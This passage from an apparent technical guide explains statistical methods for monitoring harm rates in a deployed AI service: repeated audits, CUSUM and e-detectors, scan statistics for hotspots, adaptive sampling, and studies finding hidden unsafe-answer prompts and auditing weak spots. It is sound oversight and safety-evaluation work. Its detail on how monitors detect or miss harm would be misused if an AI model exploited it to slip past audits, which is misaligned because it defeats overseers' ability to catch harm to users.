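Under the fixed plan, the auditor reads 105,000 conversations and acts if at least six are harmful. When the harm rate is 1 in 40,000, the chance of a false alarm is 5%. If the rate stays there all year and the 52 weekly audits are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%, and the expected number is 2.6. Each false alarm leads to an unnecessary week of tighter filters, which wastes about $90,000, so the expected waste is about $230,000 a year.

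The same plan is much less likely to raise a false alarm when a service has a lower harm rate. At a steady 1 in 100,000, the chance is only 4% over a year.

### False alarms per year and delay

For a repeated audit, the useful measures are how often false alarms occur and how long a real rise goes unnoticed. Statisticians call the average time to a false alarm, when nothing has changed, the average run length. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) defines the false alarm rate as the reciprocal of the average run length. The weekly plan has an average run length of 20 weeks. The detection delay is the average time from a real rise to the alarm. If the rate jumps to 1 in 10,000, the plan takes 1.05 audits on average to detect it, because the first audit misses only one such rise in twenty.

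An auditor can estimate the costs of false alarms and delay in dollars. If the harm rate jumps to 1 in 5,000, each week without tighter filters costs a net $120,000. In that case, a false alarm costs about as much as five days of delay.

A stricter weekly test would reduce false alarms. To have at most a 5% chance of one in a year, the auditor has to cut the weekly chance to about 0.1%. To keep the chance of a missed alarm at 5% as well, the auditor would have to read 207,000 conversations a week and act on finding 14 or more harmful ones. That doubles the weekly reading, so it makes sense to look first at methods that also use earlier weeks' results.

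### Comparing a series with an outbreak

In 1984, Pedigo and van Schaik designed a plan for the green cloverworm, the soybean caterpillar mentioned earlier. As Rincon and colleagues describe it, growers counted the adult moths in traps every two or three days and compared the series with two typical paths over nine sampling periods, one that led to an outbreak and one that stayed at ordinary levels. The plan is an SPRT that compares each count with the counts expected on that date under the two paths.

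If harms are independent, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

Σ [xᵢ × ln(uᵢ/vᵢ) − (uᵢ − vᵢ)]

where xᵢ is the number of harmful conversations found in week i, and uᵢ and vᵢ are the numbers expected on the outbreak and ordinary paths. Pedigo and van Schaik used the negative binomial version, with k set to 1.16.

Suppose the auditor of the invented service reads 40,000 conversations a week. The rate stays at 1 in 40,000 on the ordinary path and doubles every two weeks from that level on the outbreak path. With 5% error rates, the auditor acts when the sum reaches 2.94. The table shows two services, each with ten harmful finds in four weeks.

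| Week | Expected, ordinary | Expected, outbreak | Running sum if the counts are 1, 2, 3, 4 | Running sum if the counts are 4, 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | −0.07 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.32 | 2.05 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 1.61 | 2.30 |
| 4 | 1 | 4.0 | 4.15 | 0.69 |

Only the rising series sets off the alarm. A test that pooled the four weeks would treat the two services alike.

However, the alarm is late, because the outbreak has already reached the break-even rate of 1 in 10,000 by week four. With 105,000 conversations a week, the alarm would come by week three more than half the time.

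In Rincon and colleagues' simulations, the cloverworm plan raised false alarms in 7% of cases and missed 14% of outbreaks, although Pedigo and van Schaik had set both error rates at 1%. The 1% rates apply only to populations that follow one of the two paths exactly, and most of the simulated populations lay between the two. Raising the number of traps from 5 to 30 hardly changed the share of wrong decisions, because an SPRT with more data mostly just stops sooner.

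The paths have to be estimated from past records. Bechinski, Stoltz and Lauritzen (2002), in *Forecasting outbreaks of western bean cutworm*, built a similar plan for a pest of dry beans from moth catches at 29 fields in Idaho between 1979 and 1990. They measured time in degree-days, a running total of warmth, because moths develop faster in hot years. Few AI services have a comparable record of past outbreaks. A growing season also has a known start, whereas a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) can appear in any week, perhaps after the test has already classified the service as following the ordinary path.

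### Letting the result set the next date

A low count could also justify waiting longer before the next audit. Nyrop and van der Werf (1994), in *Tripartite classification and adaptive frequency classification sampling plans for monitoring*, compared two ways of doing this for spider mites on New York apple trees.

The first, a three-way plan, runs two SPRTs on the same sample. One tests whether the density is above the threshold for spraying. The other tests whether it is above 40% of that threshold, the level from which a mite population growing at the usual rate would reach the threshold in 14 days. The grower sprays if the density is above both levels, checks again in seven days if it is between them, and waits 14 days if it is below both.

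The second plan keeps the upper test but replaces the lower one with an estimate of mite density. The grower takes the upper confidence limit of that estimate, works out how long mites would take to grow from that density to the threshold, and waits 7, 14, 21 or 28 days accordingly.

In simulated 98-day seasons with growing mite populations, both plans led to spraying before the density passed about 15 mites per leaf, the level at which mites become hard to control. The second plan needed fewer visits but more leaves per visit. Nyrop and van der Werf judged it cheaper overall because travelling to an orchard probably costs more than checking extra leaves. Nyrop's group had earlier found that three-way plans timed spraying better than fortnightly checks and took less sampling than weekly ones.

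Both plans led to spraying too often when mite numbers stayed just below the threshold. For a population 30% below it all season, with at most 50 samples per visit, the chance of spraying was 42% under the three-way plan and 87% under the other plan. This is again the problem of repeated false alarms. Nyrop and van der Werf point out that if each visit has an even chance of ending in a decision to spray, the chance of spraying within three visits is 87.5%.

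Raising the thresholds by 20% cut the second plan's figure from 87% to about 30%. However, some spraying happened later, and the 95th percentile of density at spraying rose to 17 or 18 mites per leaf in two of the simulated populations. The sampling effort also rose to about that of the three-way plan, which eliminated the second plan's savings. Doubling the maximum sample to 100 helped too little to justify the extra sampling.

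For rare harms, longer waits between audits save little reading. If harm can double every two weeks, 60,000 clean conversations put the upper limit at the invented service's action threshold, so the auditor would have to start again at once. A clean sample of 120,000 allows a two-week wait and 240,000 a four-week wait, and both average 60,000 conversations a week. The schedule that requires the least reading, about 170,000 every three weeks, averages 57,000 a week. When sampling is automatic, longer waits save no trips either, so a fixed weekly audit is usually simpler. It also leaves less time for a sudden jump, such as one caused by a model update, to go unnoticed.

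### Adding up small excesses

A CUSUM chart (short for cumulative sum) needs no starting date. It uses the same likelihood ratio as the SPRT but never lets good results build up credit. Shin and colleagues write it as

Mₙ = Lₙ × max(Mₙ₋₁, 1)

where Lₙ is the likelihood ratio for the latest batch of data. Whenever the running ratio M falls below 1, the next batch starts again from 1. A year of clean audits therefore can't hide a bad month.

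The arithmetic is simple for the invented service if the auditor reads 37,000 conversations a week. With the earlier rates of 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 10,000, each harmful conversation multiplies the ratio by 4, and the week's harmless ones together divide it by 16. The auditor can therefore track a score instead of the ratio. Each week, the auditor adds the number of harmful conversations to the score, subtracts 2, and replaces any negative result with 0. A score of 3, which corresponds to a ratio of 64, raises the alarm. Weekly counts of 1, 3, 2 and 4 give scores of 0, 1, 1 and 3, so the alarm comes in the fourth week, although none of these counts would have raised it alone.

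The next table gives the average number of weekly audits until an alarm when harms are independent, the judge makes no errors and the chart starts at 0.

| True harm rate | 105,000 a week, act on six | 37,000 a week, act on five | 37,000 a week, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 40,000 | 20 | 380 | 220 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 2.3 | 25 | 12 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

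The chart requires about a third as much reading as the original plan and raises a false alarm roughly once in four years, rather than once every 20 weeks. However, it is slower to detect a rate at or just above the threshold. Compared with separate audits of the same size, its main advantage is that it detects moderate rises in half the time, though it raises more false alarms. If the rate jumps to 1 in 5,000, one week's sample is usually enough to detect the change under any of the plans.

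The 220 weeks depend on knowing the ordinary rate and on the counts behaving as assumed. The e-process version gives a weaker guarantee under weaker assumptions. In the betting picture from the last section, the auditor now stakes a fresh imaginary dollar every week and adds it to whatever the earlier stakes have become:

Mₙ = Lₙ × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1)

After n weeks the auditor has put in $n, and fair bets can't turn that into more than $n on average. If the alarm sounds when the money reaches $52, a false alarm therefore takes at least 52 weeks on average. Weekly results don't have to be independent, as long as each week's bet is fair given everything before it. Shin and colleagues recommend this version over CUSUM when both use the same guaranteed limit, because it never sounds later than CUSUM does.

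An average of 52 weeks before a false alarm still allows many false alarms in the first year. Saha and Ramdas (2026) state in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* that, with an alarm level of A, the chance of a false alarm within m rounds is at most m/A. To keep that chance to at most 5% over a year of weekly audits, the auditor has to raise the level from $52 to $1,040. The higher level takes only about two more harmful conversations to reach, because each one multiplies the money by four.

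An auditor who wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the service's whole life has to shrink the weekly stakes so that they never total more than a dollar. Later changes then take longer to detect, and the delay grows with the logarithm of the time the service has already run. For most audits, a yearly limit on false alarms is more sensible.

Saha and Ramdas also cover the case where nobody knows the ordinary rate. Their detector tests every possible steady rate at once and raises an alarm only when none of them fits the whole series. This suits a new service, but it detects only changes in the rate. If the rate has been too high since the first day, the detector raises no alarm, so the auditor still needs to test the rate against the threshold.

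Model updates raise a different difficulty, because each new version needs its own check. Dubey and Huo calculate in *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) that if an operator certifies 100 versions of a system with a 5% risk of error each, the chance that at least one certificate is wrong is 99.4%. Splitting a single 5% risk among the versions keeps that chance just under 5%. Their method, designed for a question-answering service, also runs one betting account across all versions without resetting it. The operator must finalize each version before collecting fresh test questions for it.

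They tested the method by replaying a language model's results on a set of exam questions. All 210 runs with a harmful shift raised an alarm within 5,000 questions, and none of the 222 runs with a harmless shift or no shift did. When they swapped in a weaker model, its error rate was 8.9% with fresh calibration, under the 10% target, but 15.4% with the old model's calibration. These error rates are about 2,000 times the harm rates that matter at the invented service, and the operator learned the right answer to every question the monitor used. The test therefore doesn't show how quickly an auditor would detect a rare harm.

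CUSUM can also run inside a single answer. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) used it to detect where a model starts making things up. In the cases it caught, CUSUM took 11 to 13 tokens (short pieces of text) to raise an alarm, while a detector that judged each token separately took 31 at the same false alarm rate.

### Pinterest's alerts

Pinterest measures violations daily, so it has to decide which movements deserve attention. According to Dobi and colleagues, it averages the last seven days and alerts the responsible staff member when the weekly figure shifts by more than a set amount. That amount is the minimum detectable change, the smallest that a test with a 5% false alarm rate would catch 80% of the time. If h is the margin of error on one day's estimate and θ₀ the usual rate, then

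minimum detectable change ≈ 0.76 × h/θ₀

The 0.76 comes from comparing two separate seven-day averages. In three policy areas, the minimum detectable change was 6.0% of the usual rate with 50,000 labels a day, 6.5% with 100,000 and 5.0% with 10,000. Detection was least sensitive in the area with the most labels. This can happen because the areas differ in how common violations are and how good the models are.

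The invented service can't detect a 5% change, which would take about 125 million conversations a week, more than twelve times its traffic. At a harm rate of 1 in 20,000, a weekly sample of 105,000 contains about five harmful conversations, and that number would have to nearly triple for a comparison of two weeks to detect the change reliably.

The formula also assumes that errors on different days are independent. At Pinterest they often aren't, because content, policies and the judge can shift for days at a time. If errors on any two days of the week had a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the seven-day average would be 2.8 times as large as it would be if they were independent. Dobi and colleagues therefore treat the formula as a best case and check it against past fluctuations.

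In many policy areas they find that sampling error contributes less to daily movements than changes in the mix of topics and the judge's handling of ambiguous cases. More labels don't help with either. At the invented service, a drift in the judge's false positive rate from 0.10% to 0.11% would add about ten flags to the weekly sample, twice the number of real harms. The auditor can address drift by having the judge regularly relabel a fixed set of old conversations. For topic shifts, the auditor can calculate a rate for each topic and combine the rates using the same topic shares every week.

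Pinterest gives special attention to widely viewed posts that the judge flags on several consecutive days. Experts decide whether each one shows an unclear policy, a new kind of threat or a mistake by the judge. Pinterest then clarifies unclear policies, takes enforcement action against new threats and improves the prompt when the judge was wrong.

### What to do after an alarm

The first response to an alarm can be limited. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists recalibration, falling back to another system, an audit, human review and suspending a single feature. The more an action costs, the more harm there must be to justify it. In the table, the costs of restricting an application and withdrawing the model are invented, and the last three rows use the earlier figure of $200 per harmful conversation.

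| Action | Cost | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Have people check the flagged conversations | A few hours | Any alarm |
| Draw a second sample | Another 105,000 labels | An alarm that survives the check |
| Restrict one application | $2,000 a week | More than 10 harmful conversations a week in that application |
| Tighten the filters for everyone | $120,000 a week | Two samples that both exceed the limit |
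| Withdraw the model | $1 million a week | A rate above about 1 in 900 |

Checking whether the harms are real comes first, because a faulty judge would mislabel a second sample in the same way. If they are real, a fresh sample from the same week shows whether the first one was unlucky. Requiring both samples to contain at least six harmful conversations cuts the chance of a false alarm in a year from 93% to 12%, but raises the chance of missing a rate of 1 in 10,000 in any one week from 5% to 10%. When the rate is 1 in 40,000, the second samples add only 5% to the year's reading, so this takes much less reading than a weekly sample of 207,000 conversations.

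The overall rate can't show which application to restrict. However, the average application has only 5,000 conversations a week, so a model judge can label all of them, which eliminates sampling error.

The limit for withdrawal is based on comparing it with tighter filters. Filters would cost $120,000 and leave 40% of the harm in place. Withdrawal would remove the rest for another $880,000, which is worth spending only above 11,000 harmful conversations a week. A rate that high is also quick to recognise, because a sample of 10,000 would contain about 11 harmful conversations, compared with about one at the break-even rate for the filters. For harms with a fixed ceiling, however, a single confirmed case may be reason enough to withdraw the model while the company investigates.

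### Checking whether the action worked

Suppose the rate is steady at 1 in 40,000, a false alarm occurs, and the company tightens its filters. At that rate, samples that trigger the alarm contain an average of 6.5 harmful conversations, compared with 2.6 in an ordinary week's sample. The count would therefore drop by about 60% the following week even if the filters did nothing, which is the same drop the filters are supposed to produce. This effect, called regression to the mean, will make almost any response to an alarm look successful.

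The auditor can partly correct for this by drawing a new baseline sample from the log of the week before the action. That sample must play no part in the decision to act, so the second sample in the table above can't be used. The new baseline removes the bias from acting on a sample that happened to contain unusually many harms. But the week itself may have been unusually bad, and the harm might have faded without the action as users lost interest.

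A randomised comparison deals with both problems. The company tightens the filters for a random half of accounts and leaves the rest unchanged, and the auditor compares the two halves over the same period. Any general decline affects both halves. The company should assign whole accounts instead of single conversations, because a user whose request is blocked may try again in a new conversation. If a few accounts cause most of the harm, chance may put most of them in one half, so the analysis has to allow for clustering.

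Such a comparison requires reading far more conversations than raising the alarm did. If the rate is 1 in 10,000 without the filters and they prevent 60% of harm, an auditor needs about 290,000 conversations from each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if harms are independent. To reduce labelling in its experiments, Pinterest uses a labelled random sample to estimate how often posts with a given risk score break the rules, then applies those rates to much larger logs. This is risky when the filter relies on the same score, because blocking high-scoring conversations will lower the estimated rate of harm even if harm that the score misses continues unchanged.

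When a harm is severe, a company may be unwilling to leave half its users unprotected. It can instead add the filter to all accounts over several days, in random order, and compare the accounts that already have it with those that don't yet.

The auditor also has to decide when to lift the filters. Because they prevent 60% of harm, an underlying rate of 1 in 10,000 appears in the logs as 1 in 25,000. That is below the action threshold of 1 in 20,000, but lifting the filters would bring the full rate back. The underlying rate is below the threshold only when the measured rate is below 1 in 50,000. If the harm is mild enough, the auditor can measure the underlying rate directly by leaving the filters off for a small random group of accounts.

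## Finding hotspots

An auditor can know the overall harm rate without knowing where the harm is. Suppose the auditor reads 120,000 random conversations and finds six harmful ones. That is 1 in 20,000, half the break-even rate, so tighter filters for everyone wouldn't be worthwhile if the rate is steady. But four of the six come from one application, which supplied only 600 of the sampled conversations. Its harm rate is 1 in 150, compared with about 1 in 60,000 for the rest of the service.

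That application has about 50,000 conversations a week, so at the estimated rate of 1 in 150, about 333 of them are harmful. Restricting the application is worthwhile if it has more than 10 harmful conversations a week. Four finds are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the 95% interval runs from 1 in 550 to 1 in 59. Even the low end means about 90 harmful conversations a week. The estimate of 1 in 150 is probably somewhat too high because of regression to the mean, and the auditor needs a fresh sample from the same application to correct it.

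Smaller hotspots can escape the sample altogether. The table shows what the same 120,000 readings reveal about applications with a harm rate of 1%.

| Share of traffic | Harmful conversations a week | Conversations sampled | Chance of finding none | Chance of finding two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 | 12 | 89% | 0.6% |
| 0.05% (average) | 50 | 60 | 55% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 120 | 30% | 34% |
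| 0.5% | 500 | 600 | 0.2% | 98% |

An application with 0.1% of the traffic has 100 harmful conversations a week, and the auditor still has a 30% chance of finding none of them. Pooling four weeks of samples cuts that to under 1%, provided the application's harm rate stays the same throughout. The auditor would have to read about 300 conversations from each of the 2,000 applications, or 600,000 in total, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one harm in any one application with that harm rate.

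### Scanning for the worst group

When several people in one town get the same cancer, health officials also have to ask whether the cluster is larger than chance would produce, because some town will always have the most cases. The biostatistician Martin Kulldorff published the usual method for testing this, the spatial scan statistic, in 1997. The bibliography of SaTScan, the program built for it, lists studies of brain cancer in Los Alamos, gonorrhoea in Baltimore and COVID-19 in New York.

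An auditor can apply it to the six harms above in five steps.

1. List the candidate groups before looking at the harms. Here they are the 2,000 applications.
2. For each group, calculate the number of harms to expect if harm were spread evenly over the sample. The application with 600 of the 120,000 conversations should have 6 × 600/120,000 = 0.03.
3. Calculate how much better a separate, higher rate for that group explains the data than one common rate does.
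4. Keep the highest score among all the groups.
5. Find out by simulation how often luck alone produces a score that high.

With c harms in the group, C in the whole sample and E expected in the group, the score in step 3 is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

score = c × ln(c/E) + (C − c) × ln((C − c)/(C − E))

A group with no more harms than expected scores 0. For the suspicious application, the score is

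4 × ln(4/0.03) + 2 × ln(2/5.97) = 19.6 − 2.2 = 17.4

so a separate rate makes the data about 35 million times as probable. That figure looks decisive, but it flatters the hotspot, because the auditor picked both the group and its rate after seeing the results. An average application with 60 sampled conversations and a single harm scores 4.9, which is a ratio of about 130 to 1, and any harm at all will give some application a score like that.

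Each simulation scatters six harms at random over the 120,000 sampled conversations, scores all 2,000 applications and records the highest score. The p-value is the share of data sets, including the real one, whose highest score is at least 17.4. An output log from the R Project (2024) shows 999 simulations, with candidate areas holding up to half the population. If none of the 999 reaches 17.4, the p-value is 1 in 1,000, the smallest possible with that many simulations.

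The test compares each group with the rest of the same sample, so it won't detect a model update that doubles the harm rate in every application. The auditor still has to test the overall rate against the threshold.

"Spread evenly" can also allow for known differences. According to Northern Kentucky University's *Kulldorff's Spatial Scan Statistic*, the expected numbers can follow any known function, such as population size and risk. Suppose the suspicious application gives relationship advice, and harm is eight times as common in that topic as on average. The expected number rises from 0.03 to 0.24 and the score falls from 17.4 to 9.1. The sample still contains about 17 times as many harms from this application as expected for its topic, down from 133 times before the adjustment, so the topic explains only part of the excess. The adjustment doesn't affect whether restricting the application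 is worthwhile, because the application has about 333 harmful conversations a week either way.

### The price of searching 2,000 applications

If harm is spread evenly, the chance that at least four of six harms land in one application named in advance, with 0.5% of the sample, is about 1 in 108 million. But the auditor didn't name the application in advance, and searched 2,000 groups, any of which could have produced an equally striking result by chance. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the probability by the number of groups searched, which gives at most 1 in 54,000, so a hotspot this strong would still be very unlikely if harm were spread evenly.

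An auditor has to correct the test for the number of applications. The chance that a particular average application receives any of the six harms is only about 0.3%, so testing each application at the usual 5% limit would flag practically every application with a single harm, every week. The correction lowers the limit to 5%/2,000, or 1 in 40,000. When the whole sample contains six harms, it then takes two to flag an average application or one with 0.1% of the traffic, and three to flag one with 0.5%.

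If all 2,000 applications were the same size, six harms spread at random would fall in six different applications more than 99% of the time, so even two harms in the same small application are unusual.

The correction should cover the whole search. The common mistake is to browse the results, notice one odd group, and test only that one. An auditor who scans every week for a year runs 52 searches instead of one, which raises the chance of a false alarm as strong as the example to at most about 1 in 1,000. Someone who also splits applications by day, topic and country can reach hundreds of thousands of groups. Many of those groups overlap, so multiplying the chance of a false alarm by the number of groups overcorrects. Simulation accounts for the overlap, as long as the program searches the simulated data exactly as the auditor searched the real data.

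Health departments that scan daily can also find that clusters are too large to be useful, or that signals are late, missed, false or too numerous. A tutorial that SaTScan lists explains how to tune the system to address these problems. The settings include limits on cluster size, corrections for the day of the week, and a way to distinguish new clusters from old ones that have gained a few cases. An auditor needs that last feature too, because without it an application already under investigation will trigger a signal every week.

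### What replaces distance

The auditor has to decide what makes two conversations close, because conversations don't have locations on a map as towns do. Close conversations may share an account, an application, a topic or a time, or they may have similar embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

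The choice of grouping can create a hotspot or hide it. Suppose the four harms from the suspicious application are all about medicines, come from four different accounts, and use nearly the same unusual wording. The next table shows how those four harms score under four groupings, using invented group sizes.

| Grouping | Sampled conversations in the group | Harms in the group | Score | Upper limit on the chance of luck, after correction |
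|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 2,000 applications | 600 | 4 | 17.4 | 1 in 54,000 |
| One of 50 topics (health) | 12,000 | 4 | 5.6 | 6% |
| One of 3,000 groups with similar wording | 40 | 4 | 28.2 | under 1 in a billion |
| One account | 1 | 1 | 9.0 | certain |

Grouping by topic hides the hotspot because thousands of harmless health questions dilute the four harms. Grouping by account puts each harm in a separate account. Each of those accounts gets a high score, but the score is meaningless because every harm has to fall in some account. Grouping by similar wording gives the strongest signal here, and would also catch a jailbreak that users had each tried once, across forty applications. Grouping by application would work better for a badly written system prompt, which affects one application's users whatever they ask.

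Sensible auditors will therefore scan several groupings and correct for having searched all of them. A burst of harm from 10 p.m. to 2 a.m. falls into two calendar days, so a scan can use windows that start at any hour. For topics that form a hierarchy, such as health, medicines and overdoses, a related program called TreeScan searches every level.

Embedding groups are the easiest to misuse. An auditor who reads six harmful conversations and then looks for a common feature will always find one. The program should form the groups from all the sampled conversations before anyone labels them. Embeddings also mainly capture what a text is about, so a novelist and a poisoner asking about the same poison may be grouped together. Tests by Angell and colleagues showed that even close rewordings of a prompt can get very different answers.

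### Following up each find

Adaptive cluster sampling, which the statistician Steven Thompson proposed in 1990, adds to the sample as the auditor finds harms, whereas a scan works on a sample already drawn. The auditor starts with a random sample of units. Whenever a unit contains a harm, the auditor also reads its neighbours, and repeats this for each harmful neighbour until no new harms appear. The harmful units that lead to one another in this way form a network.

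Suppose the invented service's 500 weekly harms come from ten rings of five accounts, each ring linked by a shared payment card. In every ring, the accounts produce 30, 10, 5, 4 and 1 harmful conversations. An auditor reads 5,000 of the 500,000 accounts and finds one with a single harm. By tracing its card, the auditor finds the other four accounts in the ring, for a total of 50 harms.

Simply adding those to the sample would give 50 harms in 5,004 accounts, or about 5,000 a week, ten times the true number. To correct for the search, the auditor replaces the count of each account in the original sample with the average count of its network:

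estimated harms per account = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)/n

Here n is the size of the original sample and wᵢ is the average for the network that account i belongs to. An account without harms counts as a network of its own, with an average of 0. The ring averages 10 harms per account, so the estimate is 10/5,000 per account, or 1,000 a week. That is still twice the true number, but 61% of such audits miss the ring and give an estimate of 0, and over many audits the estimates average 500, which is the true number.

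With the follow-up, the estimate is 1,000 a week whichever member of the ring the auditor drew, rather than 100 or 3,000 depending on the member. By reading four more accounts, the auditor gets an estimate as precise as one from a random sample of accounts about twice as large.

The saving depends on harm counts varying within a network. If every account in a ring produced 10 harms, following the card would add nothing to the estimate. Following it also adds nothing when the unit is a single conversation marked harmful or harmless, because each harmful conversation counts as 1 and the average for its network is also 1. An auditor who finds four harms in one application and then labels all 50,000 of its conversations will learn a lot about that application, but the best simple estimate for the service remains six in 120,000. Pooling those labels with the original sample would give about 1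 in 500, which is forty times too high.

Following up also doesn't help the auditor find the first harm. In the example, the auditor misses all ten rings in 61% of audits whether or not they follow up. Following up can also add a lot of reading. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, a sample of 120,000 produces 120 false flags, and reading the rest of each flagged application would add nearly 600,000 conversations. Someone should therefore confirm a harm before the auditor extends the sample. A large network can also use up the budget, and if the auditor stops the search early, the correction no longer works because the average covers only part of the network.

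I would therefore use adaptive sampling mainly to find the extent of a problem, and rely on the original random sample for the rate.

### Questions that have not failed yet

The same idea of neighbours can help choose which questions to ask a model repeatedly. A question that got five harmless answers may still get a harmful one later, but asking every question hundreds of times is impractical. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) tests whether early failures can help identify which other questions to keep asking.

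Two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, answered 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark. Each model answered every prompt five times, then 150 times in a separate run. Qwen's rate of unsafe answers was almost the same in both runs, 7.50% and 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer about doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Five answers per prompt were enough to measure the average rate, but far too few to find all the prompts that can produce unsafe answers.

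The researchers then trained a program on the results of the five-answer run, using each prompt's embedding and text features such as length and readability. The program ranked prompts that had not yet failed, none of which shared an intent with any prompt in its training data.

| | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with no failure in five answers | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Share of these that failed in the 150-answer run | 16.0% | 3.8% |
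| Share that failed among the top-ranked tenth | 40.8% | 7.1% |
| Share of all hidden failures in the top-ranked tenth | 25.4% | 18.7% |

For Qwen, retesting the tenth of prompts that the trained program ranked highest uncovered 201 hidden failures, 2.54 times the roughly 79 expected from a random tenth. A much simpler rule, which ranked prompts by their similarity to the five closest prompts that had already failed, did nearly as well, at 2.40 times. For Gemma, the trained program found 1.87 times as many hidden failures as random choice, and the simpler rule found 1.68 times as many. Embedding similarity therefore helps locate harm, but about three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were outside the top tenth. Broadwater and Broadwater warn against treating a low score as evidence of safety.

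Some of the hidden failures may also be the judge's mistakes. A single flag in 150 answers was enough for a prompt to count as a failure, and in a check of 200 answers, a human rater rejected about a fifth of the judge's flags. The researchers repeated the test on a smaller benchmark, but it had only 2 to 21 hidden failures, depending on the settings and the definition of failure. They haven't tested the ranking on real traffic.

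### Betting against one group after another

People who test AI systems often search less formally. They try a few cases, notice a weakness, try more like it, and stop when they are convinced or run out of time. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) works out what such a search can prove, even when it covers only 10 to 50 cases. The search can test for a failure mode, which the paper defines as a group that makes up at least a share ε of the traffic and on which the system's average score is below a limit q. It can't measure the system's overall average performance, because the auditor deliberately looked for difficult cases.

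They set up two null hypotheses, which are the claims that the tests try to refute:

- The model's null is that no failure mode exists, so every group of at least size ε scores q or better. Refuting it shows that the system is not robust.
- The auditor's null is that the auditor's search will succeed. At some point within a budget of m cases, it will settle on groups that score below q. Refuting it means that the system has passed this particular audit.

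The auditor tests the model's null with an e-process, the betting method described earlier. Each time, the auditor picks a group, draws a random case from it and bets that the system will fail. Suppose q is 85% correct answers and the auditor bets that the rate is 60%. Each wrong answer multiplies the money by 0.40/0.15, or 2.67, and each right one by 0.60/0.85, or 0.71. If the group scores 85%, the average multiplier is exactly 1. If it scores 60%, the money should reach $20 after about 16 cases, by Wald's approximation.

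The auditor can change groups after every case without a Bonferroni correction, because all the bets draw on one pot of money. An auditor who bets on harmless groups loses some of it.

Zhou and colleagues compare four versions of the bet. The basic version fixes the suspected rate, at 60% in this example, while the adaptive version estimates it from earlier cases. Each also has a variant that divides the starting money among many possible starting times, so that bad bets made while the auditor is still learning don't use up all of it.

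The auditor's null is harder to test, because an unsuccessful search might succeed on the next case. The researchers prove that no valid test with a 5% error rate can have more than a 5% chance of correctly rejecting this null before case m. The auditor therefore waits until case m to start betting that the chosen groups score better than q. Each test can use the full 5% error rate, since the two nulls can't both be true.

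The researchers used 448 difficult science questions to simulate a model that did badly in chemistry. Its chemistry accuracy ranged from 25–40% in the worst version to 60–77% in the mildest, and its accuracy in other subjects was at least 85%. An automated auditor used each question's embedding to predict where the model was weak, and updated its predictions after every answer. It could check up to 250 questions, and m was 40. The adaptive bet with divided money detected the weakness most often. Auditors that sampled evenly from known groups, or that fixed their strategy beforehand, did much worse. An auditor that knew the weak group from the start could finish in 15 to 25 questions.

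They also audited a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from hospital notes. People had checked its output in 28 categories on 81 notes. It was right 88% of the time overall, above the 83% threshold, but 11 categories were below the threshold, the worst at 58%. Without being told the categories, the auditor learned to concentrate on the weak ones, and the same version of the bet again did best.

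The most important result for anyone reading an audit report is that weak auditors often refuted the auditor's null when the model had a serious weakness in chemistry. The mathematics was correct. Their search had failed to settle on a weak group, so the model "passed". A pass shows that the system is robust only if the search is certain to end up in a failing group whenever one exists. Zhou and colleagues prove that under this condition the two nulls become exact opposites as the budget grows without limit. No real audit has an unlimited budget, and the researchers leave measuring an auditor's strength to future work. One practical check would be to plant a known weakness in a test copy of the system and see whether the auditor finds it.

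All the experiments set the minimum group size ε to 5%. The suspicious application in the example has only 0.5% of the traffic, so it would not count as a failure mode at that setting. An auditor can choose a smaller ε, but then has many more groups to search.

Once a scan has flagged the application, though, the betting test can quickly confirm the hotspot. The auditor draws new conversations from the application and bets on a harm rate of 1 in 150 against a limit of 1 in 10,000. Each harmful conversation multiplies the money by 67, so one confirmed harm among the first 180 conversations is enough to reach $20. If the rate really is 1 in 150, the chance of finding at least one harm in those 180 is about 70%. The 600 conversations that led to the flag can't count towards the $20.

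### Clues from user reports

User reports are a poor measure of the amount of harm, but they may show which groups are harmed disproportionately. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) compares each group's share of reports with its share of users. A group that makes up 2% of users but files 6% of reports is overrepresented by a factor of three.

A group that is overrepresented in reports may be harmed more often, or it may just report harm more often. If the auditor assumes that the group files at most b times as many reports per harm as the average user, then by Bayes' rule a group overrepresented by a factor of β has a harm rate at least β/b times the average. In one of the paper's examples, β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, so the group's harm rate is at least 1.4 times the average. This bound depends on the assumed value of b, which can't be estimated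 from the reports alone.

Dai and colleagues run a separate betting test for each group as reports arrive, and apply a Bonferroni correction. With 2,000 applications and a 5% error rate, a $1 stake on an application has to grow to $40,000 instead of $20 to raise an alarm. Winning bets multiply the stake, so reaching $40,000 takes about three and a half times as much growth on a logarithmic scale as reaching $20. In the paper's vaccine example, which had 29 groups, the correction delayed the first alarm only slightly.

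That example used American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Set to detect groups overrepresented at least twofold, the betting test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241, on 8 May. Later studies confirmed that young men were at the highest risk. But the researchers knew to look at myocarditis. An auditor who doesn't know which harm to expect would have to search many kinds of complaint as well as many groups.

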